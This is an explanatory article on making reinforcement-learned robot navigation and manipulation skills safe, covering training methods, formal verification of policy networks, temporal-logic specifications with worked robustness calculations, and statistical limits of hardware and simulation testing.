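# Safety assurance of learned robot skills: combining reinforcement learning with formal verification in navigation and manipulation

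## Learned robot skills and what a safety proof says about them

A learned robot skill is a bounded behaviour, such as driving to a charging dock or grasping a cup, that a robot carries out with a neural network instead of hand-written rules. Engineers usually train the network by reinforcement learning (RL). A robot, most often a simulated one, tries actions, a program scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the network until the scores rise. RL works for tasks that nobody knows how to write down as rules, but engineers cannot check the resulting network by reading it, because it is a list of numbers. One response is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model meets a precisely written requirement in every case within a stated range. The value of such a proof for a physical robot depends on exactly what the proof covers.

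### Where the learned parts sit

A mobile robot runs several layers of software at once. Its sensors include cameras, wheel encoders and often lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. A localisation module combines their readings to estimate where the robot is. A task planner sets the order of jobs, such as finding the dirty cup, taking it to the kitchen and then recharging. Skills carry out each job, and low-level motor control turns a skill's commands into wheel or joint movements many times a second. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes similar layers, from discrete models for long-horizon planning down to differential equations for control.

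RL is used in this stack mostly to learn skills, while the planner and the motor loops can stay conventional. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues trained a navigation skill for the TurtleBot 3, a small, cheap research robot that had to reach a target through an arena without a map. At each time step, the network receives an observation of nine numbers: seven lidar distances from beams 30° apart, each with a range of one metre, plus the angle and distance to the target. The network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons and three outputs, one for each action (move forward, turn left, turn right), with 483 trained weights and biases in total. The function from observation to action is called the policy.

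An episode is one attempt, which ends when the robot reaches the target or hits something (or when time runs out). The reward is the score for each step. Amir and colleagues used

reward = 3 × (previous distance to target − new distance) − 0.001,

with a final +1 for arriving and −1 for a collision. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted; the algorithms that do this belong to the section on training.

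Suppose the target in that formula is 2 m away, with distances in metres and discounting ignored. A robot that arrives scores about 6 + 1 = 7, one that crashes 0.3 m short of the target scores about 5.1 − 1 = 4.1, and one that stands still for the whole episode scores slightly below zero. A crash near the target therefore scores far higher than a cautious standstill. This reward is sensible for getting a robot moving, but it expresses "never collide" poorly. Other designs put more weight on clearance. For example, the TurtleBot3 skill in *ROVER* (2025), which reads 24 lidar points and picks one of five turning speeds, is also penalised for being near obstacles.

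A grasping skill has the same parts with different contents. The observation is typically a camera image plus the position of the gripper, the action is a small movement of the hand or fingers, and the reward may be a single bit per episode: the cup is off the table or it isn't. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, describe a training system called HIL-SERL in which a human operator takes over to correct the arm and the corrections join the training data. It brought precise manipulation tasks to near-perfect success within a few hours. The camera image makes such a skill much harder to verify than the TurtleBot's. An engineer can state sensible limits for nine numbers, but nobody has a formula for the set of pixel arrays that show a cup.

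### Why a high success rate is not a guarantee

Amir and colleagues kept only the 780 policies that had succeeded in at least 96% of training attempts. They then used Marabou, an off-the-shelf verifier for neural networks, to check whether a policy could ever output "forward" when an obstacle was close ahead and the robot had room to turn. They ran this check for obstacles straight ahead, slightly left and slightly right, and 752 policies failed at least once. When they added checks for three kinds of endless turning on the spot, 778 policies failed at least one of the six checks.

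Reinforcement learning (RL) optimises average reward, so a policy can score well and still fail badly on rare occasions. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) selected the five best of more than 250 policies in Particle World, a simple two-dimensional simulation, and recorded no collisions in 100 random trials. The verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. In a separate measurement, the same policies collided at rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If those rates are per run, even the policy that collided most often had a better than even chance of completing 100 runs without a collision.

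The 752 failures show that the policies lack the property being checked, but not how often the robots would crash. Amir and colleagues treat every combination of lidar readings within their limits as possible, reasoning that a robot without a map can meet any arrangement of obstacles. Some of those combinations may never occur in a given building.

Testing, falsification and formal verification are three ways to look for such failures, and people often confuse the terms. Testing executes some cases and records what happened. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, defines falsification as finding disturbances in the environment that make the system fail. Formal verification covers all cases within a model and ends either in a proof or in a counterexample, which is a concrete input or run that breaks the requirement.

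The TurtleBot experiments checked 780 policies for three types of collision, a total of 2,340 questions. The verifier found violations in 2,126 of them. A gradient-based search, which nudges an input step by step in the direction that makes the bad action more likely, found 1,421. The search missed the other 705, which is why Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) stress in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that failing to find a counterexample guarantees nothing. Complete verification takes more computing time. Questions about a single step usually took seconds, but those about twelve consecutive turns usually took hours, and 9.6% of all queries reached the 12-hour limit without an answer.

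Developers can use fast and slow safety checks at different stages. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) estimates violations from samples during training, then checks the finished policies exhaustively over the input ranges that its safety properties cover.

### Writing the requirement down

A verifier needs a specification, a requirement precise enough for a program to check. A specification in Linear Temporal Logic (LTL) combines statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (⇒). LTL also has operators for time, which are X (at the next step), F (at some point from now on), G (always from now on) and U (one thing holds until another does). For example, "never collide" is written G ¬collide, and "every request gets a response" is written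 G (request ⇒ F response).

A formal specification can be precise and still state the wrong requirement. Tumova and colleagues give an LTL formula for a robot that patrols a building and must keep off an epoxy floor. The formula ends with ¬G epoxy, which by their own definitions means "not always on the epoxy", so a robot satisfies that part by leaving the epoxy floor once. The intended requirement is G ¬epoxy, but a verifier would prove the written formula just as rigorously.

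LTL has no metres or seconds. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) adds both: its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its time operators carry an interval. Take the requirement "always stay 0.3 m from obstacles and reach the dock within 60 s". Let o be the distance to the nearest obstacle and d the distance to the dock, both in metres. Then

φ = G[0,60] (o ≥ 0.3) ∧ F[0,60] (d ≤ 0.1).

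Translating the English sentence required decisions about details it left open. "Reach" means "come within 0.1 m", and "always" means "during these 60 seconds". The dock must not count as an obstacle, or no robot could both reach it and avoid every obstacle.

STL also yields a number, the robustness, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates the formula. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the rules in threshold form. The robustness of o ≥ 0.3 is o − 0.3, and that of d ≤ 0.1 is 0.1 − d. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller value, "or" the larger. G takes the minimum over its interval and F the maximum. Here is an invented run with a reading every ten seconds:

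| Time (s) | o (m) | o − 0.3 | d (m) | 0.1 − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 4.00 | −3.90 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 3.10 | −3.00 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.30 | −2.20 |
| 30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1.50 | −1.40 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.60 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The obstacle half of φ has a robustness of 0.05 m, its minimum, reached at 30 s. The dock half has a robustness of 0.07 m, its maximum, reached at 60 s. The robustness of φ is the smaller of the two, 0.05 m, so the run satisfies φ with 5 cm to spare. If the robot had passed the obstacle at 0.25 m, the robustness would have been −0.05 m, and the run would have violated φ.

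The margin also allows for measurement error. If every distance in the table is wrong by less than 5 cm, the run still satisfies the formula at those seven instants, but it may have violated the formula between them. At a top speed of 0.1 m/s, the robot could have moved half a metre towards a stationary obstacle and back between two readings. With ten readings a second, it could have moved only 5 mm towards the obstacle and back.

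The score of 0.05 comes entirely from the obstacle, so it also doesn't reflect that the robot docked at the last permitted moment. The robot went from just outside the tolerance to inside it between 50 s and 60 s, and a short delay might have made it fail. Tumova and colleagues point to a separate measure, temporal robustness, for delays of this kind.

### Four things a safety claim can be about

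A safety claim covers all runs, not just the one in the table. "This skill never brings the robot within 0.3 m of an obstacle" can refer to the network alone, a closed-loop model, a physics simulator or the physical robot.

The network alone is a function from nine numbers to an action. One could prove, for example, that its output is never "forward" when any lidar beam reads 0.35 m or less. This claim does not involve time or position. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) also analyzes the network alone, computing guaranteed bounds on a navigation policy's outputs when the observations are off by a limited amount. "Reachability" in the title refers to the outputs the network can produce, not the places the robot can reach.

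A closed-loop model adds equations for how the robot moves and what its sensors then read. A result about the network can be extended to this model by deduction. Suppose the robot starts at least 0.3 m from everything, obstacles stand still, one forward step covers at most 5 cm, and turning on the spot changes no distance. Suppose also that at least one sensor beam detects every obstacle within 0.35 m in front. Then no single step can bring the robot closer than 0.3 m to an obstacle, so no sequence of steps can either.

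That last assumption is false for the TurtleBot. Its neighbouring beams are 30° apart, which leaves a gap of about 18 cm at a distance of 0.35 m, and a chair leg easily fits in that gap. If one were there, the claim about the robot's motion would fail even though the proof about the network would still be valid.

Amir and colleagues linked successive observations without a full model by making the robot turn by exactly the angle between two adjacent beams. After a right turn, the old readings shift by one place and only one reading is new. This let them prove properties of sequences of turns on the spot, but the method doesn't describe what the sensors read after the robot drives forward.

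A proof about the closed-loop model carries over to a physics simulator if every step the simulator produces is one that the model allows, a condition called containment. If the model permits forward steps of up to 5 cm and the simulated wheels sometimes move the robot 6 cm, the theorem is still true of the model but no longer applies to the simulator. Engineers can usually check containment only by sampling, so from this stage on the guarantee depends on both a proof and a premise supported only by observation. The premise is also demanding. Manganaris and colleagues report that methods which propagate whole sets of states through a model need highly accurate, deterministic models in particular formats, and have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems. A single simulated run that violates a proven property is still useful because it reveals a wrong assumption or a bug.

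Results from a simulator don't prove how a physical robot will behave. They support only an empirical inference that the robot will match the simulator to within a measured error, under conditions similar to those of the measurement. For grasping, one obstacle is that a physics engine reports an object's position and orientation exactly, whereas a real robot has to estimate them from its cameras. SafeManip, Wan and colleagues' set of temporal safety checks for manipulation, reads the simulator's state directly and leaves the perception needed on hardware to future work. Later sections cover the other sources of mismatch.

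Failures carry over from a verified model to a physical robot much more easily than guarantees do. Amir and colleagues took configurations in which the verifier had predicted collisions or endless loops, reproduced them with a physical TurtleBot, and confirmed the bad behaviour. One run is enough to confirm a failure, but no number of good runs proves that a failure will never happen. A safety guarantee for the physical robot therefore has to hold through every step from the proof to the robot, or come from a model with error bounds wide enough to include the real robot's behaviour.

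Manganaris and colleagues divide the work into specification, policy learning and verification, in that order, and a complete project adds later steps. Engineers first write the specification, train the policy, and test it in simulation, searching for counterexamples. They then prove what they can about the network and the closed-loop model, and add a run-time component that replaces unsafe actions in cases the proof doesn't cover. After that, they combine the skill with others, measure the models' errors on hardware, and revise the guarantee to account for those errors. Finally, they assemble the evidence into an argument that the robot is safe enough for a stated use.

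## Training navigation and manipulation skills

### One training run for lidar navigation

The TurtleBot navigation task is small enough to check a training step by hand. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2022) uses almost the same set-up as the study of 780 TurtleBot policies, with the same nine inputs, three actions and reward formula. Its network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons instead of 16, giving it 1,475 weights and biases. The team trained it in a simulator they built on the Unity3D game engine.

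The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO works in rounds, whose steps *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) sets out. In each round, the program runs the current policy and records what happens, estimates how good each action was, and then uses that data to adjust both the policy network and a value network V, which predicts the total reward still to come from a given observation. The next round starts with fresh data from the adjusted policy.

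During training, the policy outputs a probability for each action and the program draws one at random, so the robot tries different things. The program then computes the action's advantage, meaning how much better things went than the value network predicted. In its simplest form this is

A = reward + γ × V(next observation) − V(observation),

where γ is the discount factor, here 0.99. Suppose V is 4.0 and the robot drives 5 cm towards the target. The reward is 3 × 0.05 − 0.001 = 0.149. If V is 4.2 at the new position, the advantage is 0.149 + 4.158 − 4.0 = 0.307. If the same action had ended in a collision, the episode would be over and the advantage would be −1 − 4.0 = −5.0. Real implementations blend such estimates over many steps.

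PPO then changes the policy's weights to increase the average, over all recorded steps, of a quantity that *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) writes out as

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ).

Here r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds r between the two limits. If ε = 0.2 and the old probability of "forward" is 0.50, raising it to 0.60 after the good step gives r = 1.2 and a score of 0.368. Raising it to 0.70 gives the same score, so the larger change gains nothing. After the collision, lowering the probability to 0.40 improves the score from −5.0 to −4.0, and lowering it further gains nothing. If an update instead raises the probability to 0.70 after the collision, the minimum is the unclipped value of −7.0, so clipping does not reduce the penalty.

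Clipping keeps one batch of data from changing the policy too much, but it doesn't help prevent rare crashes. A collision in one step out of 10,000 lowers the average reward by only 0.0005.

Across more than 100 runs with different random seeds, the success rate of plain PPO settled around 87%. Even among agents that succeeded about 95% of the time, some turned left and right on the spot, some made a long right turn where a short left turn would do, and some failed to drive towards a target straight ahead when the path was clear.

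### Grasping, and moving base and arm together

Distance to the target is a poor reward for grasping, because a hand can hover next to a cup for ever without picking it up. Engineers therefore often split the reward into stages. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile ManiBench*, used

R = R_d + (1 − f) × R_a + f × (R_g + R_m + R_s).

The term R_d penalises the distance from hand to object and from object to goal. While the flag f is 0, R_a rewards the hand for approaching the object. Once the hand is close, f becomes 1 and the policy receives a grasp bonus (R_g), a reward for moving towards the goal (R_m) and a bonus for getting the object there (R_s). The flag depends only on distance, so the policy also receives the grasp bonus when the hand is near the handle but not holding it.

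The MobileManiBench benchmark has two simulated robots on wheeled bases: the G1 with a two-finger gripper and the XHand with a dexterous hand. It contains 630 objects in 20 categories and five skills (open, close, push, pull and pick). Wang and colleagues used RL to train a separate policy for each of 1,182 combinations of robot, object and skill. Each policy outputs a small wrist displacement and finger commands, and a geometric calculation finds the base and arm movements that produce the displacement. The mean success rate was 89.6% for the G1 and 92.9% for the XHand.

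An attempt counts as a success if the grasp point on the object reaches its goal within 300 steps, even if the arm hit the table on the way. The policies worked in simplified scenes and received the object's exact position from the simulator. The paper's subtitle refers to simplifying "model verification", which here means benchmarking, and the paper contains no proofs about any policy. The RL policies generate 300,000 successful example runs, and the team uses them to train and compare vision-language-action models, which map camera images and an instruction to robot movements.

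In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave the policy direct control of a Toyota HSR robot's base and arm. Thirty times a second, the policy sets three base velocities and five arm joint positions, plus the gripper when picking. The grasp term in the reward requires the fingers to press with more than 0.5 newtons in roughly the right direction. Success has a weight of 20, and a mistake that ends the episode has a weight of −20. Reward keeps accumulating while the cube stays at its goal, so getting it there quickly increases the total, but a rushed grasp may knock the cube away.

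### Parallel simulation, randomisation and risk

Groom and colleagues ran 4,096 copies of the simulated robot at once. If each copy contributes 96 steps to a round of PPO, the round has 393,216 steps, or about 3.6 hours of robot time at 30 decisions a second. They also adjusted the difficulty automatically. The picking task had 20 levels, and a copy moved up one level when it grasped the cube and moved down when it failed.

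Because simulated data is so easy to produce, engineers can vary the simulator itself. Domain randomisation changes properties such as friction, mass or lighting at random during training, so that the policy cannot depend on one exact value. Training can also add random errors to the sensor readings. Groom and colleagues added errors of up to 10 cm to depth measurements and up to 3 cm to the cube's position. Such ranges are useful later because a verifier can check every value in them, whereas training only samples from them. Neither technique helps with simulator errors that nobody thought to vary.

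Rendering depth images for thousands of robots takes too much graphics memory, so the team trained in two phases. A teacher policy learned from 168 numbers, including an exact scan of obstacle heights. A student policy then learned to copy the teacher's actions using a depth image and the robot's joint readings. Because the student is a different network, a proof about the teacher would not apply to it.

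To account for risk, the method's value network predicts 200 points of the distribution of possible returns instead of a single average. Suppose five equally likely outcomes are −20, 5, 10, 12 and 13, with a mean of 4. At a risk setting of β = +1, the method's Wang metric gives the worst outcome a weight of 0.56 instead of 0.20, which lowers the value from 4 to about −7.7. PPO uses this lower value, which reduces the estimated benefit of actions that might end badly.

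In tests across 32 environments per task, risk-aware students performed about as well as risk-neutral ones. The main evidence that risk settings affect performance comes from 800 runs of a single difficult pick, with the cube near the edge of the robot's reach. Risk-averse settings improved the average over the worst 20% of runs. Risk-seeking settings gave a higher overall average because the robot grasped sooner, but the results varied more. Behaviour deteriorated at the extreme settings, and the team could not train a picking policy with plain PPO or with CVaR, another risk measure. All of these results come from simulation, and the value network's distribution covers the simulator's randomness but not its errors.

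### Human corrections on the real robot

HIL-SERL, presented in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), trains on the physical arm rather than in a simulator, although data is harder to collect that way. The first step is to train a classifier to recognise success from camera images, typically with 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples. The classifier is generally more than 95% accurate on test data. It supplies the reward, 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, so the task requirement is defined by a neural network that is sometimes wrong.

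An operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations and watches the robot practise, taking over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for trouble. PPO throws data away after each round, but HIL-SERL stores it and reuses it. The operator's actions go into two stores, one for demonstrations and one for practice, while the policy's own actions go only into the practice store. Each training batch takes half its data from each store, which gives the corrections extra weight. A network Q(s, a) learns the value of taking action a in situation s by moving towards

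reward + γ × Q(next situation, next action),

and the policy shifts towards actions with a high Q. This is also why Luo and colleagues warn against long takeovers that end in success. The recorded data then show success following a situation in which the policy was failing, and Q becomes too optimistic.

The trained policies succeeded in 100% of trials on every task, including inserting memory cards and fitting a timing belt. Imitation learning with the same amount of human data averaged 49.7%. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but the timing belt took six. The policies completed the full assembly of an IKEA shelf in 10 out of 10 trials, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26% at 95% confidence.

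*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower success rates for HIL-SERL. After adapting the public code to its own robot, the group measured 0% to 16.7% on five tasks, against 91.7% to 100% for its own method. HIL-SERL failed all 60 trials of picking up a plug and inserting it into a power strip, although the original team had reported 100% on a similar task with a USB connector. The second group was testing a competitor, and its 60 trials per task came from final policies, not from repeated training runs. Differences in the adapted code, the operators or the training budget could explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a 100% success rate on one workbench is weak evidence of performance on another. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) also points out that methods of this type do not explicitly address visual robustness.

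During training, the operator and a compliant arm controller protect the hardware. Once the skill runs without the operator, any safety requirement must be built into the policy or enforced by another component.

### Penalties and cost limits

The simplest way to include a safety requirement is to subtract reward for breaking it. In the TurtleBot reward, crashing 0.3 m short of the target scores 2.9 less than arriving, and each step subtracts 0.001. A shortcut that saves 50 steps gains 0.05, so it raises the expected reward if it adds less than 1.7 percentage points to the crash risk (0.05 / 2.9, ignoring discounting). With a collision penalty of 100 instead of 1, this threshold falls to about 0.05 percentage points. No finite penalty reduces it to zero, and adding a rule can force engineers to retune the penalties for the others.

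Constrained RL separates the task from the rules. Let J_R be the expected reward of a policy π, and J_C its expected cost, for example the number of rule violations per episode. The aim is to maximise J_R while keeping each cost J_Ck at or below a limit d_k. The Lagrangian combines these into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ λ_k × (J_Ck(π) − d_k), with every λ_k ≥ 0.

Training maximises L over the policy and minimises it over the multipliers λ. (Corsi and colleagues print the minimum and maximum the other way round, which would minimise the reward.) Each multiplier is a penalty weight that adjusts automatically during training. If the limit is 1 violation per episode and the policy commits 13, an update with step size 0.01 raises λ by 0.12. Once the policy commits fewer than 1, λ falls again.

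The limit applies to the average number of violations per episode, so a policy that breaks the rule 13 times in one episode and never in the next 12 still meets a limit of 1.

Corsi and colleagues applied this method to the three turning faults. They wrote each rule as a scenario, a short program that monitors the robot's actions and blocks some of them. For instance, one scenario blocks a right turn after a left turn until the robot has moved forward. The cost increased by 1 each time the policy chose a blocked action. The rules target wasted motion rather than collisions.

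The standard Lagrangian method reduced violations but failed to reach a high success rate. The team therefore kept the multipliers at zero until the robot succeeded in over 60% of its last 100 episodes, and capped their total so that the reward always kept at least half the weight. The cap stabilises training, but the penalty for violations stops rising once the cap is reached, even if violations continue.

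With all three rules active, success settled around 95%, compared with 87% for plain PPO. The baseline had committed about 13, 3 and 17 violations per episode of the three rules, and these almost disappeared. The team then gave 60 policies from each group to the verifier Marabou, with one question per rule and a limit of 36 hours per question:

| Training | Violation found | Rule proved | No answer in time |
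|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 171 | 0 | 9 |
| With the three rules | 31 | 113 | 36 |

Training with rules made proofs possible where there had been none. But 22 of the 60 constrained policies could still turn back and forth on the spot, even though this behavior had nearly disappeared from the measured runs. The paper claims in its introduction that the result proves the method produces agents safe to deploy in any environment. That claim is far too strong, and the paper states in its limitations section that the method does not completely guarantee safety.

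### Rewards from temporal logic

Penalties and costs work well for single actions, but many requirements concern the order of actions. For example, a robot may have to "fetch the cup, then go to the dock, and never touch the epoxy floor". At the kitchen door, the right direction depends on whether the robot already has the cup, and the nine lidar and target numbers don't include this. An automaton can track it with four states: no cup yet, cup in hand, finished, and failed. The program adds the current state to the policy's observation and gives a reward when the automaton advances. The robot and automaton together are called a product model.

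The choice of automaton matters for tasks that never end, such as patrolling two offices. According to Manganaris and colleagues, the first method, from 2014, used Rabin automata, which require the robot to visit some states infinitely often and others only finitely often. Later work showed that no reward based on this condition works for every task. Büchi automata only require infinitely many visits to an accepting state, so a reward for each visit suits them much better. However, deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every requirement, and nondeterministic ones may require choices that depend on future events. Researchers settled on limit-deterministic Büchi automata, whose few nondeterministic choices depend only on what has already happened.

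With Signal Temporal Logic, the robustness of a finished run can also be used directly as its reward. With distance measured in metres, the run with 5 cm to spare would receive a reward of 0.05.

*A Formal Methods Approach to Safe, Composable, and Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Belta, 2021) describes a project in which two robots serve food. The specification requires them to deliver hot dogs and drinks on request, wait when there is nothing to deliver, and always avoid collisions. The project uses automata to generate rewards, but enforces safety with control barrier functions, mathematical conditions that directly restrict the robots' actions. This division seems sensible because the policy can trade off an automaton-based reward like any other reward.

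### Why most LTL objectives carry no finite-sample guarantee

A weaker guarantee, called probably approximately correct (PAC), is that after a known number of trials the learned policy is probably close to the best possible one. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that an LTL formula allows an efficient PAC guarantee across all environments only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it.

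Suppose a robot must never touch the epoxy floor and can patrol at two speeds. At one speed, each step has a one-in-a-million chance of skidding onto the epoxy; at the other, the chance is zero. On an endless patrol, the robot is certain to fail at the first speed, yet 10,000 trial steps at that speed have only a 1% chance of revealing a skid. More trials would help in this case, but for any fixed number of trials, there is an environment where skids are so rare that the trials would probably miss them. If the patrol lasts only 600 steps, choosing the wrong speed matters little, because it adds at most 0.06 percentage points to the risk of failure.

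The theorem implies that no algorithm can guarantee success in every environment after a set number of trials, though training may still succeed in a given building. The easiest way to avoid this limit is to add a deadline. For example, "reach the dock within 60 s" is finitary if the robot acts at fixed intervals. Extra knowledge also helps. If an engineer knows that the chance of a skid is either zero or at least 0.1% per step, about 4,600 steps without a skid rule out the dangerous case with 99% confidence.

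The automaton rewards are substitutes for the LTL formula. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) calls such substitutes "LTL-in-the-limit" because they match the formula only at a limit that their extra settings never reach. The paper proves that an objective is PAC-learnable if a program can compute how many steps of a run are enough to determine its score to any desired accuracy. Discounted reward meets this condition because later steps count for less and less. With γ = 0.99 and at most 1 point per step, everything after step 1,000 adds less than 0.005 to a possible total of 100. "Never touch the epoxy" fails the condition because a run with no violation so far can still violate it at any later step.

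### Design choices that decide whether a verifier can finish

Engineers choose the policy's inputs, network and actions before training, usually for performance. The same choices largely determine whether a proof is feasible afterwards.

| Skill | Inputs | Network | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot navigation | 9 numbers | 2 hidden layers, 64 neurons in total | 3 discrete actions |
| MobileManiBench, G1 robot | 146 numbers | 4 hidden layers, 3,072 neurons in total | 7 continuous values |
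| Risk-aware navigation (student) | 5,091 numbers, mostly depth pixels | image layers, memory layer, 3 further layers | 8 continuous values |
| HIL-SERL | one or more 128 × 128 images plus robot state | pretrained image network plus further layers | continuous arm motion, discrete gripper action |

The inputs to a learned skill determine whether engineers can formally state the verification question. Camera images make this especially hard because a single colour image of 128 × 128 pixels already contains 49,152 numbers.

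How hard a network is to verify depends on its size and activation functions. A ReLU neuron passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so the network is linear once a verifier has fixed which neurons are on. A network with 64 ReLU neurons has up to 2^64 combinations of on and off neurons, or about 18 billion billion. Verifiers rule out most of them quickly, but each added neuron can double the number. Smooth functions such as tanh cannot be split into linear cases this way, so a verifier has to enclose their curves in approximate bounds. A memory layer makes verification harder because the output also depends on earlier observations.

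Discrete actions make a safety requirement easier to state. For a robot with three possible actions, "never drive forward here" means that "forward" never has the highest score. For an arm with seven continuous outputs, engineers first have to decide which combinations of movements are dangerous, and this usually depends on where the arm is.

Policies that behave better can also take longer to verify. The verifier ran out of time on 36 questions about the policies that Corsi and colleagues trained with rules, against nine for the baseline. A verifier can stop as soon as it finds one violation, but to prove that there are none it has to cover every case.

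### Retraining on counterexamples

When a verifier finds a counterexample, an obvious next step is to turn it into a training situation, continue training, and verify again. Manganaris and colleagues describe a version by Zhu and colleagues (2019), who first approximated a learned policy with a short symbolic program and then revised the program whenever verification found a counterexample. Manganaris and colleagues note that researchers have tried such program-based policies only in grid worlds, simple car and quadrotor models, and simulated walking. Related methods that add counterexamples to human demonstrations have mostly been used in similarly simple settings.

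When a verifier checks only the network, its counterexample is a set of nine input values. To train a robot on it, someone has to build a scene in which the lidar would produce those values. Such a scene may not exist, in which case training on the counterexample wastes effort and may make the policy unnecessarily cautious.

Retraining a network to fix its output for one input can also change its output for any other, so every earlier proof has to be run again. Checking three rules, with a limit of 36 hours each, could take up to 45 days over ten rounds on a single machine, and the tenth round is not guaranteed to find fewer violations than the first. An alternative is to train many policies and keep those that pass, but only two of the 780 TurtleBot policies passed all six checks.

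## Testing skills in simulation and on hardware

Engineers freeze a candidate policy's weights before testing it, whether they retrained a single policy or selected one from hundreds.

### Building a test campaign

The docking skill from the STL example must keep the robot at least 0.3 m from obstacles and reach the dock within 60 s. To test it, the team first defines a scenario distribution, which specifies what varies between runs, over which ranges, and how often each value occurs. For docking, the variables would include the starting position, the furniture, people walking past, wheel grip and lidar noise. A program then draws scenarios at random from this distribution. Each draw has a seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a run, so an engineer can replay any run that ends in a collision.

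The team also needs separate criteria for success and for violations, because a single run can contain both. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven large pretrained robot policies, most of them vision-language-action models. Each policy made 50 attempts per task in simulated kitchen or tabletop scenes. A program recorded whether each attempt succeeded and whether it broke rules such as "keep a stable grasp until release". The study divided the number of violations by the number of times a rule applied, so that a policy doesn't look safe merely because it rarely picks anything up.

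Failed attempts had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per occasion as successful ones, but successful attempts also had violations, which a test campaign that counted only successes would have missed. In plating and serving tasks, the violation rate was about 0.10 among successful attempts and 0.06 overall.

On the tabletop tasks, policies that succeeded more often committed fewer safety violations (correlation −0.99). In the kitchens, policies that succeeded more often tended to commit more violations (+0.66), but this correlation covered only five policies and was not statistically significant. The tabletop result contradicts Wan and colleagues, who write that results from benchmarks of this kind consistently show that policies completing more tasks are not safer.

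Engineers can vary one thing at a time to find out why a policy fails. *MANIGUARD* (2026), another simulated manipulation benchmark, rephrases an instruction while keeping the task, robot and cameras fixed. Such runs aren't random draws from the scenario distribution, so a team should leave them out when it estimates the failure rate.

Teams test in simulation first because they can run thousands of trials overnight without breaking anything. On hardware, someone has to reset the scene after every run, so tens of trials are more realistic. The team should choose the scenes and the number of trials in advance, and count any run in which the operator presses the stop button as a failure. If the team repeats some scenes in both settings, it can use SureSim, a method in Wan and colleagues' survey, which shifts the simulated estimate by the average difference between the paired trials. For example,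 if the simulated success rate is 96% and the robot does 10 points worse on hardware in the paired scenes, the estimate becomes 86%.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose no run fails. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

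| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 18 | 15.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large n, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure is close to 3/n. Eighteen hardware trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate above one in seven. A single failure in 100 runs raises the limit from 3.0% to about 4.7%.

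As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains for autonomous vehicles, the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5%. Saying that the rate is below the limit with 95% probability also requires a prior belief about the rate. With a prior that treats every rate as equally likely, the chance that the eleventh run fails after ten without failure is 1 in 12.

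The limit also applies to one run at a time. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper about when to let an automated system act without review, gives the example of a 0.5% failure rate. Over 1,000 unattended actions, that means five expected failures and a 99.3% chance of at least one. Showing that a skill meets a stricter target, such as working 99.999% of the time, takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, or seven months of non-stop testing at one minute per run. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, call testing for this level of reliability infeasible.

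All these figures assume that the test scenarios come from the same distribution as the robot's future work. Three thousand simulated runs without a failure bound the failure rate only in that simulator, over the ranges the team chose. If no scenario contained a glass door, the 0.1% figure does not apply to glass doors. The runs must also be independent. A hundred trips past the same chair in the same light may provide little more evidence than one trip. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops conservative bounds for tests that may be correlated.

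Supervision creates another mismatch. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that supervised trials measure the failure rate with a reviewer present, while the operator needs to know the rate without one. Similarly, if a tester moves a chair out of a robot's way, the trial doesn't measure how often the robot would fail without that help.

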